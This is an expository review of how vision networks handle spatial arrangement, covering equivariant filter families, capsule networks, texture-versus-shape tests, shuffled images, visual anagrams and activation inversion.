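Convolution guarantees equivariance only for shifts. Families of filters that detect transformed versions of the same feature extend it approximately to other transformations, because transforming the image moves the response from one channel to another. For example, InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors at different orientations. If their orientations were evenly spaced, rotating a curve by 36 degrees would move the response from one detector to the next. This fits the formula f(Tx) = T f(x) if T rotates the image on the left and reorders the channels on the right.

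Later layers can combine such a family into a single invariant unit. Consider four channels, each responding to the top, right, bottom or left arc of a circle, with a response of 1. A circle detector can combine them as follows:

circle = max(0, top arc above + right arc to the right + bottom arc below + left arc to the left − 3)

A complete circle gives 4 − 3 = 1. A quarter turn clockwise changes the top arc into a right arc and moves it from above the centre to the right of it. Every other arc changes in the same way, so the four terms exchange values and the result is still 1. This works because the weights have the same symmetry as the features. From one channel to the next, the detected arc and the position of the positive weight both rotate by a quarter turn.

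The circle detector is rotation invariant, but it depends on how the arcs are arranged. If each of the four arcs moves to the opposite side without turning, they form a star-like outline with sides that bend inwards. The detector has no positive weight for any arc in its new position, so its response is 0. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found units for circles and units for evolutes, which are star-like shapes. Both kinds of unit combine the same family of curve detectors, but with different spatial patterns of weights.

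The network also uses symmetric weights in the reverse direction, to build oriented features from features without an orientation. Each unit in one group responds to fine detail on a different side and a smooth area on the opposite side, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Units that detect a person beside an animal follow a similar pattern in mirrored pairs. In one unit, human features excite the left half and inhibit the right half, while dog features do the reverse. The other unit has the sides swapped. Such a pair can represent whether the person or the dog is on the left, and pooling preserves this distinction as a difference between channels.

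Some of these families lack a member, and a unit may have slightly different connections from its counterparts. Olah and colleagues chose some of their examples because the weights were especially clear, so the examples do not show how regular a typical circuit is.

Group-equivariant networks build the symmetry into the design by extending weight sharing from shifts to other transformations:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

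Here W(a → b) is the weight from unit a to unit b, and T might turn both units by 90 degrees. If two successive layers each have four channels, one for each orientation, there are 16 pairs of channels linking the layers. With 3-by-3 filters, an unrestricted network needs 16 · 9 = 144 weights. The rule reduces this to 36, because only the difference in orientation between the two channels matters. Turning the whole image then has a predictable effect, but a filter can still distinguish one arrangement of parts from another.

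To compare built-in and learned families, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1. They gave half of its features 16 rotated copies each and forced the other half to be rotation invariant. The network classified photographs very poorly, which they attribute to a lack of tuning, but it still learned families for curves, object boundaries and fur direction that resemble those in the ordinary network. This supports the idea that the families are useful for representing photographs, though the evidence comes from only one untuned model.

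### Why flipping a feature map gives the wrong picture

If channels form mirrored pairs, flipping an image changes more than the positions of the responses. The following example uses a row with a steep rise and a gradual fall. One channel measures how much the input rises to the next position, and its mirror image measures how much it has fallen from the previous one:

| Version | Input | Rise channel | Fall channel |
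|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 3 2 1 0 | 0 3 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
| Flipped input | 0 1 2 3 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 3 0 |
| Original maps, positions flipped | | 0 0 0 0 3 0 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 |

The last two rows contain the same responses in opposite channels. To get the maps of the flipped input, one must reverse the positions and exchange the channels. Reversing only the positions gives the maps of an input with three steps down followed by a large step up. If the value before the row is 0, the only input that fits these maps is −1 −2 −3 −3 −3 0. A reconstruction from them would therefore have a dip, although the flipped input has a peak.

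A similar mistake would occur in a layer with detectors for left-facing snouts. The snout response would move to the mirrored position but stay in the left-facing channel, even though the head now faces right. An observer might then blame the network for a confused picture caused by the incomplete transformation. Shifts do not cause this problem because, apart from sampling and border effects, they leave every response in its own channel.

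Researchers have tested how well a simple correction works in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They looked for a map M that converts the responses to an image x into the responses to its transformed version gx:

f(gx) ≈ M f(x)

For a flip, M first moves every response to its mirrored position. A set of small linear filters then mixes the channels, which includes swapping mirrored pairs. For most of the tests, the researchers inserted M at a chosen layer of each network and trained only the filters in M, so that the later layers could classify the transformed photographs correctly.

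When the researchers turned photographs upside down, AlexNet's error rate rose from 43% to 75%. The learned linear maps removed most of this increase, and nearly all of it in some layers, so they could convert most of the information that later layers use. The correction worked better in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones. ResNet-50 remained easier to correct at greater depth, probably because its deeper layers preserve more spatial detail.

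Left-right flips needed less correction in deeper layers. Training photographs often include objects facing both ways, and the networks' deeper layers had become less sensitive to direction. But in early layers, moving the responses to their mirrored positions without adjusting the channels considerably reduced accuracy.

The researchers also reconstructed images from the transformed responses in AlexNet's first three convolutional layers. The reconstructions looked better when M adjusted both positions and channels than when it only moved positions. This is a visual judgement, but it agrees with the classification results. A low error in predicting the responses did not reliably lead to accurate classification, so numerical similarity alone does not show that a transformation has preserved the information the network uses.

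### Hinton's objection and the capsule proposal

Filters that detect the order of parts before pooling partly answer Hinton's objection that downsampling loses the precise relations between those parts. He called pooling "a big mistake" and its success "a disaster" in a Reddit question-and-answer session, according to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014). His reason, given in the reposted session, *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), is that pools that do not overlap lose valuable information about where things are.

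Overlap between pools helps because the pattern of active pools narrows down a feature's position. Suppose there are five positions and two max-pooling windows, one covering positions 1 to 3 and the other 3 to 5. If one position has a response of 3 and the rest have 0, the windows output (3, 0) when that response is at position 2, (3, 3) when it is at position 3, and (0, 3) when it is at position 4. In the lecture slides *Taking Inverse Graphics Seriously*, Hinton (2013) concedes that overlap helps, but only as a partial remedy. He also objects that convolutional networks cannot apply what they have learned about the relations between parts to radically new viewpoints.

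The window-and-wheel filter shows that pooling doesn't necessarily make a network mistake a scrambled face for a normal one, the error known as the Picasso problem. But a filter that responds to many spacings between parts cannot measure the exact distance between them, and this filter has no built-in way to recognise the same car turned on its side. A convolutional network can learn separate detectors for different views, as InceptionV1 did for dog heads, but it needs units and training examples for each view.

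Capsules, the proposed alternative, represent a part by its *pose*, meaning its position, size and orientation. Suppose a face has its eyes in row 40 and its mouth in row 80, counted from the top. If the centre of a face lies 20 rows below the eyes and 20 rows above the mouth, the centre predicted from either part is in row 60. If the eyes and mouth are swapped, the centre predicted from the eyes is in row 100 and the centre predicted from the mouth is in row 20, so the predictions no longer agree.

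If the whole face moves down by 15 rows, both predictions become 75 and still agree. If the face doubles in size, the distances of 20 must double too, so the prediction has to take the size of each part into account. Hinton and colleagues do this with matrices. A matrix T_A gives the pose of part A in the image, and a learned matrix T_AC gives the relation between the part and the whole C. Parts A and B fit together if

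T_A · T_AC ≈ T_B · T_BC

When the viewpoint changes, the poses change but the learned matrices stay the same. The 2011 network implemented only the lowest level of this scheme and learned to extract poses from pairs of images related by a known transformation.

### How a capsule network combines predictions

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, described a complete classifier, called CapsNet. Each capsule outputs a vector. Its length represents the probability that a part or object is present, and its direction represents the pose and other properties. A capsule i sends a prediction to each capsule j in the next layer by multiplying its output uᵢ by a learned matrix, and capsule j adds up the predictions:

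sⱼ = Σ cᵢⱼ · Wᵢⱼ · uᵢ

The coefficients cᵢⱼ determine how much of each capsule's output goes to each possible whole, and they sum to 1 for every i. The network then rescales the total so that its length stays below 1:

length of vⱼ = |sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²)

Suppose there are two possible wholes, so every coefficient starts at ½, and two parts both predict the vector (1, 0) for a face. Their weighted sum is (1, 0), and the face capsule's output has length 0.5. If one part predicts (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0), the sum and the output are both zero. Conflicting poses can therefore cancel, whereas two strong scalar part responses would add up.

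The network next measures the agreement between each prediction and the resulting output by their scalar product, and increases the coefficients where agreement is high. In the example with matching predictions, the agreement is 0.5. If the predictions for the other whole cancel, the coefficients for the face rise from 0.5 to about 0.62, and the length of the face's output rises to about 0.61. Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds of this procedure, which they call routing by agreement.

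They tested CapsNet mainly on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The table compares it with ordinary convolutional networks:

| Test | Error of convolutional network | Error of CapsNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 0.39% | 0.25% |
| Pairs of heavily overlapping digits | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Digits with small unfamiliar distortions, such as rotations | 34% | 21% |

Sabour and colleagues compared networks with nearly equal accuracy on undistorted digits, so CapsNet's higher accuracy on distorted digits is evidence that it generalizes better to new poses. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a group of seven CapsNets had a 10.6% error rate, about the same as early convolutional networks. Sabour and colleagues attribute this weaker result partly to the photographs' varied backgrounds, which the model tries to account for along with the object. None of these tests rearranged the parts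 of an object, so they did not measure whether CapsNet solved the Picasso problem.

### Why capsules did not replace convolutional networks

Capsule networks never became competitive on large collections of photographs. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues report in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) that the best capsule model they knew of classified 60.07% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while leading convolutional networks and transformers reached about 90%. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) gave an early explanation, attributing the difficulty to the computation needed to group predictions repeatedly, which slows both training and classification.

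Mitterreiter and colleagues found a more basic problem when they trained 121 different CapsNet designs on distorted digits and CIFAR-10. None showed any sign of the trees that should form if capsules represent parts and wholes. In these trees, the strong connections between capsules would change with the image, linking eyes to a face in one photograph and wheels to a car in another.

In one design with 16 capsules in each intermediate layer, the routes hardly varied from image to image. By Mitterreiter and colleagues' measure, a capsule in the second or third layer effectively had fewer than two possible targets. Many capsules also became permanently inactive, and on average only 5.9 of the 16 in the fourth layer remained in use. They attribute this to vanishing gradients, where the training signal becomes too weak to change some capsules' weights. These models still classified 99.2% of the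 distorted digits correctly, so high accuracy did not require the part-whole structure that motivated the design.

Mitterreiter and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which routing did not improve classification accuracy, and one in which removing it made a network more robust to distortions. CapsNet's advantage on distorted digits may therefore come from something other than agreement between parts. These results count against this way of implementing capsules, but not against Hinton's argument about precise relations. Hinton proposed another design, GLOM, in 2021. It would build trees of parts without routing, but nobody had implemented it when Mitterreiter and colleagues wrote their review.

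*The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) treats the original routing method as an optimization problem and proves that its repeated updates converge. However, they could converge on connections that don't correspond to the parts of an object.

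## How much rearrangement changes the output of trained networks

InceptionV1 contains detectors that check the order of parts, yet BagNets classify most ImageNet photographs without relating distant parts at all. To find out how much an ordinary classifier depends on arrangement, researchers change an image, or the network's internal responses to it, and record what happens to the output. Most of these changes disturb something besides arrangement, and the tests are easiest to compare by what each one alters:

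| Test | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | The object's surface, which takes on another object's texture | The outline and the layout of the parts |
| Rearranged silhouette | Where the parts of an outline lie | Most of the local contour |
| Shuffled tiles | Where the tiles lie, and whatever crosses a cut | The inside of each tile |
| Shuffled features | Where a network's internal responses lie | The responses themselves |
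| Visual anagram | The order of 16 patches, and with it the object shown | The patches |

### Texture against shape

Early work suggested that trained networks see shape much as people do. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained only to name objects in photographs could explain many human judgements of shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, challenged this view with images in which shape and texture disagree. They used style transfer to give one object the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and made 1,280 images from 16 everyday categories. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on an icon for the category. The score, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

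shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. Their test bears on arrangement only indirectly, because an image with a cat's outline and elephant skin still has the cat's ears, legs and tail in their usual places. A network that labels this image an elephant might still give a lower cat score to a cat with normal fur and its legs above its head. The test's measure, shape bias, also leaves out wrong answers, so a network that classifies 3 images by shape, 1 by texture and 96 wrongly has a shape bias of 75%.

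To find out whether the preference comes from the architecture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet. They replaced the texture of every photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. BagNets, with their small receptive fields, had far more trouble with the new task:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy on the repainted version |
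|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Each network in the table was tested on the same kind of picture it was trained on. The gap between ResNet-50 and BagNet-33 grows from 6.5 to 30.1 percentage points, which suggests that ResNet-50 can learn to use larger structures when small ones are no longer informative. Larger structures include both long pieces of outline and relations between separate parts, and the comparison does not show which of these ResNet-50 learned.

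Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The "texture" cue also includes colours and pieces of contour, because style transfer carries them over along with texture. This cue fills the background too, so a network that adds up local evidence over the whole image receives more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. Finally, the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

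Two other experiments support the objection about the background. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture outside the object and retested 86 models. Shape bias rose substantially, by about as much as training on repainted pictures raises it, although the models had not changed. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of other objects and left the background blank. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 images and the texture for 4. It gave the texture label a higher probability than the shape label for 23 images, and the reverse for 17. Shape had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. This overall preference for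 texture is much weaker than the 83% that VGG-16 showed on the images of Geirhos and colleagues, though the set is small and the images differ in other ways too.

### Silhouettes with parts in the wrong place

Baker and colleagues also rearranged the parts of six black silhouettes (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin). VGG-19 had ranked the correct label in its top five for each intact silhouette. The rearrangement changed the overall outline but kept most of the local curves and corners. The correct label stayed in the top five for every object except the shirt, which the network labelled "sweatshirt" instead. Ten people who saw the pictures for one second named 97% of the intact silhouettes and 23% of the scrambled ones.

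In the reverse test, Baker and colleagues kept each object's outline but cut small teeth into its edge. VGG-19 recognised none of the six objects, while people named 92% of them. The researchers concluded that such networks use local pieces of contour and have no access to an object's global shape.

Scrambling the parts of the silhouettes changed the network's output, but not enough to push the correct label out of the top five. The average probability of the correct label was 2.26 times as high for the intact silhouettes as for the scrambled ones. The images with jagged edges test something else, because the edges add a new local pattern and leave the arrangement alone. Several of the network's answers for these images were curly-haired dogs.

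The human scores also need careful interpretation, because a person can notice a violin's parts and still decline to call the scrambled object a violin. One person described the scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar, and everyone remarked that the scrambled objects were not real examples of their class. VGG-19 can't decline in this way, because it has to spread its probability over 1,000 classes, none of which is for scrambled objects.

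In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) tested a gentler change on animal silhouettes. They cut each animal along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves, so that a bear's legs might face away from its head. Baker (2022) published the data as *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of human shape perception*, with the three versions labelled "whole", "fragmented" and "Frankenstein". According to York University's news site, YFile, the Frankenstein animals confused people but not the networks. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), changes to training and architecture meant to make networks more like the brain did not help, and no network accurately predicted people's answers from trial to trial.

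This change leaves each half of the animal intact, so it tests only the relation between the halves. A network that recognised a bear from its head and shoulders would be unaffected, even if it were very sensitive to how the head is put together. Doshi and colleagues point out that the flip also does not change a symmetric shape, and that plain black figures may hide subtle differences in configuration. The result is still evidence that these networks do not need the whole animal to fit together.

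### What a shuffled photograph loses

Photographs contain much more than an outline, and Burgert and colleagues tested them by suppressing one kind of information at a time. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To suppress what they call global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles, and for local shape they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid. A filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for 0.2 seconds each and chose among written category names, which avoids the problem with the icons. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs:

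| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

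EfficientNet and ConvNeXtV2 are convolutional networks, and ViT is the basic vision transformer. CLIP ViT is a transformer trained to match photographs with their captions. The finer shuffle did by far the most damage, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

The comparison between the two grids matters most for the question of arrangement. Both scramble the layout of a large object. In a 224-pixel image, the coarser grid's tiles are about 75 pixels wide and the finer grid's about 37, and the finer grid's cuts are two and a half times as long in total. A wheel or a dog's face may fit inside a 75-pixel tile but not a 37-pixel one. Much of the fall from 83% to 28% may therefore come from broken parts and from false edges at the seams.

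Even a classifier that ignores distant arrangement by design would suffer. The formula for the share of responses that are guaranteed to move unchanged with their tile, ((m − r + 1) / m)², gives these values for the 33-pixel receptive field of BagNet-33:

- with 75-pixel tiles, (43 / 75)², or 33%
- with 37-pixel tiles, (5 / 37)², or 2%

After the finer shuffle, nearly every patch that BagNet-33 examines may contain a cut, so a large drop in accuracy does not prove that a network relates distant parts of an image. A small drop is more informative. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the coarse shuffle, even though that shuffle scrambled the layout of large objects and damaged some of their parts. The correct answer therefore seldom depended on the large-scale layout in these photographs.

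The choice of photographs probably makes classifying shuffled images look easier than it is. Burgert and colleagues mostly selected images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and these may contain enough evidence to be classified correctly even after some of it is lost. The categories are also broad, so any breed of dog counts as "dog". The scoring rule, however, lowers the scores in the table, because an answer counts only if its category has a probability above 0.5. If the most probable category always counts as the answer, the basic ResNet-50 scores 36% instead of 28% on the finer shuffle, and ConvNeXtV2 scores 75% instead of 65%.

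Changing only how ResNet-50 was trained raised its result on the finer shuffle from 28% to 62%. The modern recipe uses longer training, stronger regularization and more varied distortions of the training images. Some of these distortions resemble the test. Cutout, for instance, blanks out a square of the image, which exposes the network to artificial straight edges. Burgert and colleagues mention this as a possible influence on pretrained networks. The modern network may depend less on local arrangement, or the seams may just disrupt it less.

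In a ResNet-50, 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes lost more accuracy from the finer shuffle than from smoothing. The shuffle had unusually little effect on some classes, including corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, whose repeating patterns still fit within a small tile.

### Shuffling features instead of pixels

In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) shuffled the network's internal responses and left the image intact to avoid creating seams in it. Their models have two stages.

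The first stage, the base network, is a convolutional classifier with a receptive field of 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels. Farahat and colleagues call this the "effective receptive field", but they mean the theoretical maximum. After training the base network, they removed its pooling and classification layers and froze the remaining weights. Its last feature maps, computed before any shuffling, then describe small or medium-sized pieces of the image.

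The second stage, the follow-up network, learns to classify these maps. It has 3-by-3 filters and enough downsampling to cover the whole image, and it ends in global average pooling. If it classifies better than the base network alone, it may have learned how the pieces are arranged, or the extra layers may have helped without relating any two positions. Farahat and colleagues therefore trained a control version in which every filter is 1 by 1, so that no filter combines neighbouring positions.

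In another version, they shuffled the positions in the base network's maps before passing them to the follow-up network, using the same random order for every image throughout training. A fully connected layer could learn to undo a fixed shuffle, but a convolutional layer cannot easily do so, because it applies the same filter everywhere and the original locations of neighbouring positions now differ from one part of the map to another. The shuffle moved all the channels at a position together, so it preserved which features coincide, unlike Fan and colleagues' shuffling of VGG-16, which treated each channel separately.

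Farahat and colleagues used three sets of images: 75,471 hand-drawn sketches of 125 kinds of object, 37,322 colour photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and ImageNet. The outcomes, relative to the base network alone, were as follows:

| Follow-up network | Sketches | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 filters, features in order | Large gain if the base network's field is small | Small gain |
| 1-by-1 filters | Slight gain | Slight gain |
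| 3-by-3 filters, features shuffled | Smaller gain, for fields of 11 and 23 pixels | No gain |

For sketches, most of the benefit therefore came from the arrangement of the pieces. An 11-pixel piece of a sketch has no fur or colour and contains little more than a bit of line, which could belong to almost anything. Small pieces of animal photographs already identify the class fairly well, so the follow-up network had less to add.

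A second experiment trained networks on ordered features and shuffled the features only during testing. Accuracy fell most for sketches, less for ImageNet and least for the animals, and the drop was largest when the base network had a small receptive field. Accuracy might have fallen because the networks had not been trained on shuffled features. To check this, Farahat and colleagues exchanged features only between neighbouring positions, which reduced accuracy much less. This control helps but doesn't rule out that explanation, because a local exchange also produces maps that look more like those in training.

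The effect of shuffling varied widely between image classes. For each ImageNet class, Farahat and colleagues divided the score after shuffling by the score before. With an 11-pixel base network, this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 for the classes that the network had recognised reliably, and from 0.61 to 0.96 in the set of animals. Scores for rapeseed, brain coral and zebra hardly fell, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the classes whose scores fell most. The zebra is an exception in two different tests, one on pixels and the other on features.

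These results also indicate roughly how far the relations extend. Even for sketches, widening the base network's field beyond 47 pixels (about 4% of the image's area) improved accuracy only a little. Farahat and colleagues also cropped each image repeatedly, keeping 75% of its height and width each time, until the network no longer recognised any of the crops. The networks with the largest fields recognised the smallest crops, such as a zebra's face.

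Farahat and colleagues infer that convolutional networks use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, but found no sign that the networks capture the shape of a whole object. The crops are weaker evidence for this than the shuffling, because they show only that a zebra's face is enough for the correct label. The network might still respond to a misplaced leg when the whole animal is visible.

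### Two objects from the same patches

In all of these tests, the correct answer stays the same as the arrangement gets worse, so a network may do better the more it ignores the arrangement. Doshi and colleagues instead used visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, where the correct answer depends on the arrangement. For example, the patches show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

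A diffusion model produced the pairs. At each denoising step, the model estimated the noise to remove to make the picture show a wolf. It then made a second estimate for the picture with its patches in the other order, this time to make it show an elephant. The procedure put the patches of the second estimate back in the original order, added it to the first estimate and used the sum to update the picture. Because the patches develop under both orders at once, they should also join more naturally than the tiles of a shuffled photograph.

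The set has 72 pairs from nine categories of animal. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly:

Configural Shape Score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

Random guessing would score (1/9)², or about 1.2%. A classifier that completely ignored the order of the patches would score zero, because it would have to give both pictures the same label. It could still label half of the pictures correctly.

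| Network | Trained with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | Class labels | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | Class labels | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | Class labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images and their captions | 77.78% |

People took the same test, seeing each picture for 0.75 seconds, and the best of the 86 models came close to their score.

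BagNet-33 can detect details across the new joins that reordering the patches creates, but it got only about 4 of the 72 pairs right, so details at that scale are not enough to recognise the elephant. The two pictures also differ because of cropping. Doshi and colleagues cut each 256-pixel picture down to its central 224 pixels, which removes a strip from every patch on the border. Different patches lie on the border in each order, so the two pictures the network receives do not contain exactly the same pixels. The BagNets' low scores suggest that this difference does not matter much either.

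A high score is strong evidence that a network can use arrangement, because little else separates the two pictures. A low score is harder to interpret, because the pictures imitate black paint on a grey background and a network trained on photographs may have trouble with any painting. If a model made its errors on the two pictures independently, ResNet-50's 16.7% would correspond to recognising 41% of the pictures and SigLIP's 77.78% to recognising 88%. Familiarity with drawings and paintings could explain part of that difference, since they are probably more common among captioned web images than in ImageNet. Doshi and colleagues also found that models with higher scores coped better with noisy photographs (a correlation of 0.81). They see this as a benefit of processing shape well, but the correlation could also arise if the score partly measures tolerance of unusual pictures.

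The Configural Shape Score differs from shape bias. The correlation between the two across all models was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on repainted pictures, training against adversarial examples and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer all increased shape bias, but they raised the Configural Shape Score only slightly or not at all. Heatmaps of the ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures showed that its decisions often still depended on small fragments. This network seems to have learned to resist misleading texture without learning much about how an object's parts fit together.

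Doshi and colleagues then compared the models' internal responses to three kinds of picture pair: the same patches showing different animals, different patches showing different animals, and different patches showing the same animal. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained with captions, pictures with the same patches gave the most similar responses. By the last layers, similarity depended on whether the pictures showed the same animal, not on whether they shared patches. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same patches remained the most similar through the last layer. ResNet-50 may still have encoded the arrangement, because the measure covers all the responses in a layer at once, and a difference confined to a few channels would barely affect it.

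### Where a transformer relates distant patches

In a vision transformer, image patches exchange information only through attention, so researchers can prevent the exchange over chosen distances. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides a 224-pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. They restricted one block of layers at a time. In the first condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, and in the second, only to patches farther away. The class token, an extra vector that collects information for the final answer, could always attend to the whole image.

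Limiting attention to nearby squares in the middle layers changed the class token considerably and sharply lowered the Configural Shape Score. The same limit had less effect in early and late layers. Blocking attention to nearby squares had little or no effect at any depth. A limit of two steps is 28 pixels, less than the width of one anagram patch, so each square receives information mostly from its own patch. The supervised ViT-B/16, which scored only 23.61%, depended less on distant squares.

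Doshi and colleagues conclude that interactions over more than two squares are both necessary and sufficient for the score. Their claim of necessity is well supported for the middle layers, but a test of single blocks can't establish sufficiency, because information from nearby squares can still pass through all the other blocks. In their account, which is plausible, early layers describe patches separately, middle layers reinterpret each patch using distant ones, and late layers collect the results. The oriented-head detectors in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, do something comparable when they detect whether a neck is on the correct side, but convolutional filters reach distant parts of an image only after many layers.

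### Architecture, training objective and data

Transformers have the highest scores on the anagrams, but the evidence that attention is the reason is weak. Among networks trained with class labels, ViT-B/16 got 17 of the 72 pairs right and ResNet-50 got 12, a small difference for such a small set. On shuffled photographs, the basic ViT and the ResNet-50 with modern training gave nearly the same results. Attention can relate distant patches, but training a network to name photographs may do little to encourage that. Architecture sets a firm limit only when receptive fields stay small, as in a BagNet.

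The gap between the two versions of ViT-B/16 is much larger. The one trained with labels classified 76.35% of ImageNet photographs correctly and the SigLIP version 74.96%, yet their Configural Shape Scores were 23.61% and 77.78%. Since their architecture and ImageNet accuracy are nearly equal, the difference must come from training. The training objective is one candidate, since a caption may describe what an animal is doing or how several objects are placed. But SigLIP was also trained on a different and much larger collection of images, so comparing these two models cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. DINOv2 was trained without labels or captions and still scored 61.11%, which shows that language is not essential. However, it was also trained on a different collection of images from the label-trained ViT-B/16.

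The influence of data is clearer in studies that changed only the data. Farahat and colleagues used the same networks for sketches and photographs, and found that they relied on arrangement much more for sketches. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on several kinds of image. Shuffling tiles reduced its performance more on everyday photographs than on medical or satellite images. Smoothing the texture substantially reduced performance on satellite images, where a field or a residential area is largely a pattern, and removing colour did the same on most of the medical datasets.

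Farahat and colleagues relate their findings to a known tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest features that solve the task. If fur is enough to identify most animals, training does little to teach the network where the legs belong. This would explain why the same architecture can appear to depend on the arrangement of features in one study but not in another.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

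Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues call a dense array of bottles a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call the curve of a bottle's neck local shape, and Baker and colleagues would call it a local contour feature. All three groups found that small structures strongly influence convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so the claims that such networks are "biased towards texture" and that they "rely on local shape" are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

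The claim that networks "have no access" to global shape conflicts more directly with the results of Farahat and colleagues, but the two groups asked different questions. Baker and colleagues tested what AlexNet and VGG-19 had learned from photographs, while Farahat and colleagues also asked what convolutional networks can learn if the images require it. ResNet-50 got 12 of 72 pairs right, compared with about 1 expected by chance, which suggests that even ordinary training on photographs teaches a network a little about the relations between distant parts.

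The tests also measure different abilities. The best way to recognise a dog in a shuffled photograph is by its fur or an eye, wherever it lies. This strategy fails on an anagram because both pictures contain the same fur and eye. People do well on both tasks, and transformers trained with captions come closest to them on both. CLIP kept 76% of its accuracy on the finer shuffle, the same as people, and SigLIP scored 77.78% on the anagrams. Such models can evidently use arrangement but do not need it when the parts alone identify the object, so their accuracy on shuffled photographs does not show that they ignore it.

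## What images reconstructed from activations keep

Shuffled photographs and visual anagrams show whether rearranging the parts of an image changes a network's output, but not how far into the network the original arrangement is preserved. Researchers study this by trying to reconstruct an image from the responses of a single layer. Two well-known methods led to opposite conclusions about whether the last layers of AlexNet preserve position.

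### Searching for an image that matches

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treated reconstruction as a search. They passed a photograph through a network and recorded all the responses of one layer, which together form the photograph's code, Φ₀. Then they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce

|Φ(x) − Φ₀|² / |Φ₀|² + λ · R(x)

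where Φ(x) is the code of the current image x. The first term measures how far this code is from the target. The second is a penalty on images that do not look natural, and λ sets its weight. The search has no access to the original photograph, only to its code.

The penalty R has two parts. One keeps pixel values within a normal range. The other, called total variation, discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In a single row, it raises each difference between neighbours to a power β and adds up the results. For example, the rows 0 0 3 3 and 0 1 2 3 both have a penalty of 3 when β = 1, but when β = 2 the penalty is 9 for the sudden step and still 3 for the gradual rise. Mahendran and Vedaldi mostly used β = 2, which removes isolated spikes from the reconstruction but also blurs edges.

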